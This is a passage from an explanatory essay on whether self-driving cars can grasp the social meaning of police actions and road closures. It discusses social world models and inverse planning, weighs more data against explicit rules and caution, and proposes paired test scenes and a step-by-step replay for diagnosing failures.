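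An evacuation is harder still. Drivers who hear that a bridge is closed will turn round and jam another road, even if the bridge is open. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls this reflexivity, meaning that beliefs about a social situation affect it. Officials may also open the oncoming lanes to outbound traffic, so that driving on what is normally the wrong side becomes correct. A video model could produce a convincing traffic jam and still be wrong about how drivers react to reports of a closure or which lanes they should use.

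*World Models* treats it as an open question how far realistic video improves a car's planning, even in ordinary driving, and how far it just supplies more training data.

### Models of minds and norms

Other researchers are trying to represent people's mental states directly. *Social World Models* (2025) contrasts a model that tracks only the physical state of the world with one that also tracks what other agents believe and intend. It argues that world models have historically left out beliefs and intentions because the input doesn't state them. The paper's model keeps structured records of agents' mental states and how they change. It helped AI agents do better in social interactions, but it works with text rather than traffic scenes.

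*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) gives a more exact definition. It describes a social encounter as a sequence of records, one for each moment *t*:

(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Here *s* is the state of the scene, *o* is what the agent observes, *m* is its estimate of others' mental states, *a* is its action, *d* is what it says and *r* is a set of scores for how well things went. At the Los Angeles arrest, *o* would include patrol cars and a man on the ground, and *m* might be "the officers want nobody between them and the suspect". Most driving software already has some version of *s*, *o* and *a*. But the scores in *r* measure things like the other characters' satisfaction, and nobody has shown that they would work for a car.

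One way to calculate *m* is inverse planning, which *Agentic World Modeling* traces to work on Bayesian theory of mind from 2011. The model assumes that people act sensibly for their goals, and reasons backwards from the behaviour to the goal:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(behaviour)

Suppose two patrol cars are weaving slowly across a freeway with their lights on. Before considering the weaving, the software gives a 10% chance that they are holding traffic back. Officers who are holding traffic back weave 80% of the time, and officers driving slowly for other reasons do so 1% of the time. The chance that they are holding traffic back is then

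0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.90.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation is close to what Hogan did on his first encounter. It can work without a rule about traffic breaks, but someone or something has to supply a list of possible goals that includes "holding traffic back".

Knowing what people want is also not enough to decide whether a car should obey them. The man in Denver who boxes in robotaxis with cones wants them to stay where they are. A model could infer this correctly and still not represent that he has no right to close the street. Authority depends on collective acceptance, as Searle argues, so a model of one person's mind can't represent it. *Agentic World Modeling* lists shared norms as a separate property of social worlds, alongside hidden mental states and reflexivity.

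*World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) argues that research on social world models is underdeveloped and too detached from research on physical ones. A car would need to model both at once, because it has to recognize that an officer wants it to move and judge whether there is room. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), several studies found that language models had limited ability to reason about other people's mental states. Those findings are more than a year old, and current models may well be better.

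### More data, more rules or more caution

Companies that favour more data can argue that a fleet often meets scenes that a single driver rarely sees. Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, they would meet a scene that comes up once in a million miles about 100 times a year, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 80 years. Waymo uses its own drives to find weaknesses, retrain its models and test them again, and it prefers to let data, "rather than brittle human priors", decide what matters. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar cycle at Tesla, which collects new situations from its whole fleet.

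But a person who has never seen an armed arrest will usually keep away from one. Driving experience seems unlikely to explain why people do better, because Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, more than 300 times what a person drives in 50 years at 12,000 miles a year. People have, however, spent their lives around other people and seen police work in films and on the news. This is a good reason to start from models like Gemini and Genie, which are trained on far more than driving data.

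The cycle also depends on a person or system flagging a bad drive. If a car drives smoothly through a closed scene and nobody films it, that drive might never enter the cycle. Waymo doesn't rely on scale alone. Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that deploying driverless cars safely takes more than better AI.

A different advantage of explicit rules and rankings is that people can inspect them. A regulator can read "stay put for a school bus with its signals on, even if another vehicle wants to pass" and test whether a car obeys, but can't read a neural network that way. Engineers can also write a rule without waiting for 100 recordings. But there is no obvious end to the situations that need one. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police direct it onto a detour that leads to a freeway it isn't allowed to use. He expects companies to solve such problems one at a time,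 "recall by recall".

A car that is cautious when uncertain doesn't need to interpret the scene correctly. Software that can't tell an arrest from a crash may still recognize that the street isn't normal, and can keep the car out of it while a slower model or a remote agent examines the scene. Waymo's summer update already slows a car that may be in a construction zone. But the flood recall showed that slowing down helps little if the car then keeps going. A car that waits in the wrong place can also block an ambulance.

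The best remedy depends on what went wrong. A ranking is the right fix when the car had its priorities wrong. More data should help most with missed cues and mispredictions in common situations. Caution is the only one of the three that can help the first time a car encounters a new kind of scene. For armed arrests, it therefore looks like the best option for now, even though it will sometimes hold up traffic unnecessarily.

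### Paired scenes

A good test of whether a car responds to social meaning would use pairs of scenes with the same geometry. For example, both scenes could show two vehicles of the same size driving side by side at 25 mph on a freeway, with a gap to their right. In one scene they are delivery vans, which the car may pass, while in the other they are patrol vehicles holding traffic back, so the car must not pass.

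The car should score a point only if it gets both scenes right. A car that responds only to positions and speeds will behave the same way in both and score nothing, as will a car that always holds back. Scoring the scenes as a pair avoids a weakness of ordinary tests, where a very timid car can do well on closed scenes and a very bold one on open scenes.

A car could still pass the test by learning to stay behind anything with flashing lights. Other pairs should keep the lights on in both scenes and change only what the officers want. In one scene, the patrol vehicles hold all traffic back, and in the other, an officer leans out and waves traffic past. A third kind of pair could remove the usual signs of authority, for example by having a plain-clothes detective hold up a hand in the road in one scene and a prankster do the same in the other. The right response is less clear in these scenes,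 so the scoring would have to allow for more than one good answer.

Paired scenes can show that a car ignores social meaning, but not why. To find the cause, engineers could replay a failure and correct one thing at a time, in this order, until the car behaves properly.

| Correction | Likely cause if this is the first one that works |
|---|---|
| Give the car the right answer from remote staff, if it asked | Human error |
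| Add the missing tape, cone or signal to the list of objects | Missed cue |
| Mark the street as closed | Missed meaning |
| Replace the forecast of what other people will do with what they did | Misprediction |
| Rank staying out above the competing goal | Wrong priority |

The order matters because marking the street as closed would also make up for a missed cue. Some failures will have two causes, and engineers may then find that either of two corrections is enough on its own, or that both are needed. Waymo's "and/or" suggests that some of the Bay Area cars failed for two reasons.

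Waymo's system seems well suited to such replays, because its model produces explicit lists of objects and their attributes, which engineers could edit. Its simulator can also change a scene's layout and the behaviour of the people in it. Since simulated officers may not react as real ones do, the company would need to stage some of the scenes on a closed course with actual police. It presumably still has the recordings from Los Angeles and Interstate 280, so it could try the corrections on those two incidents first.
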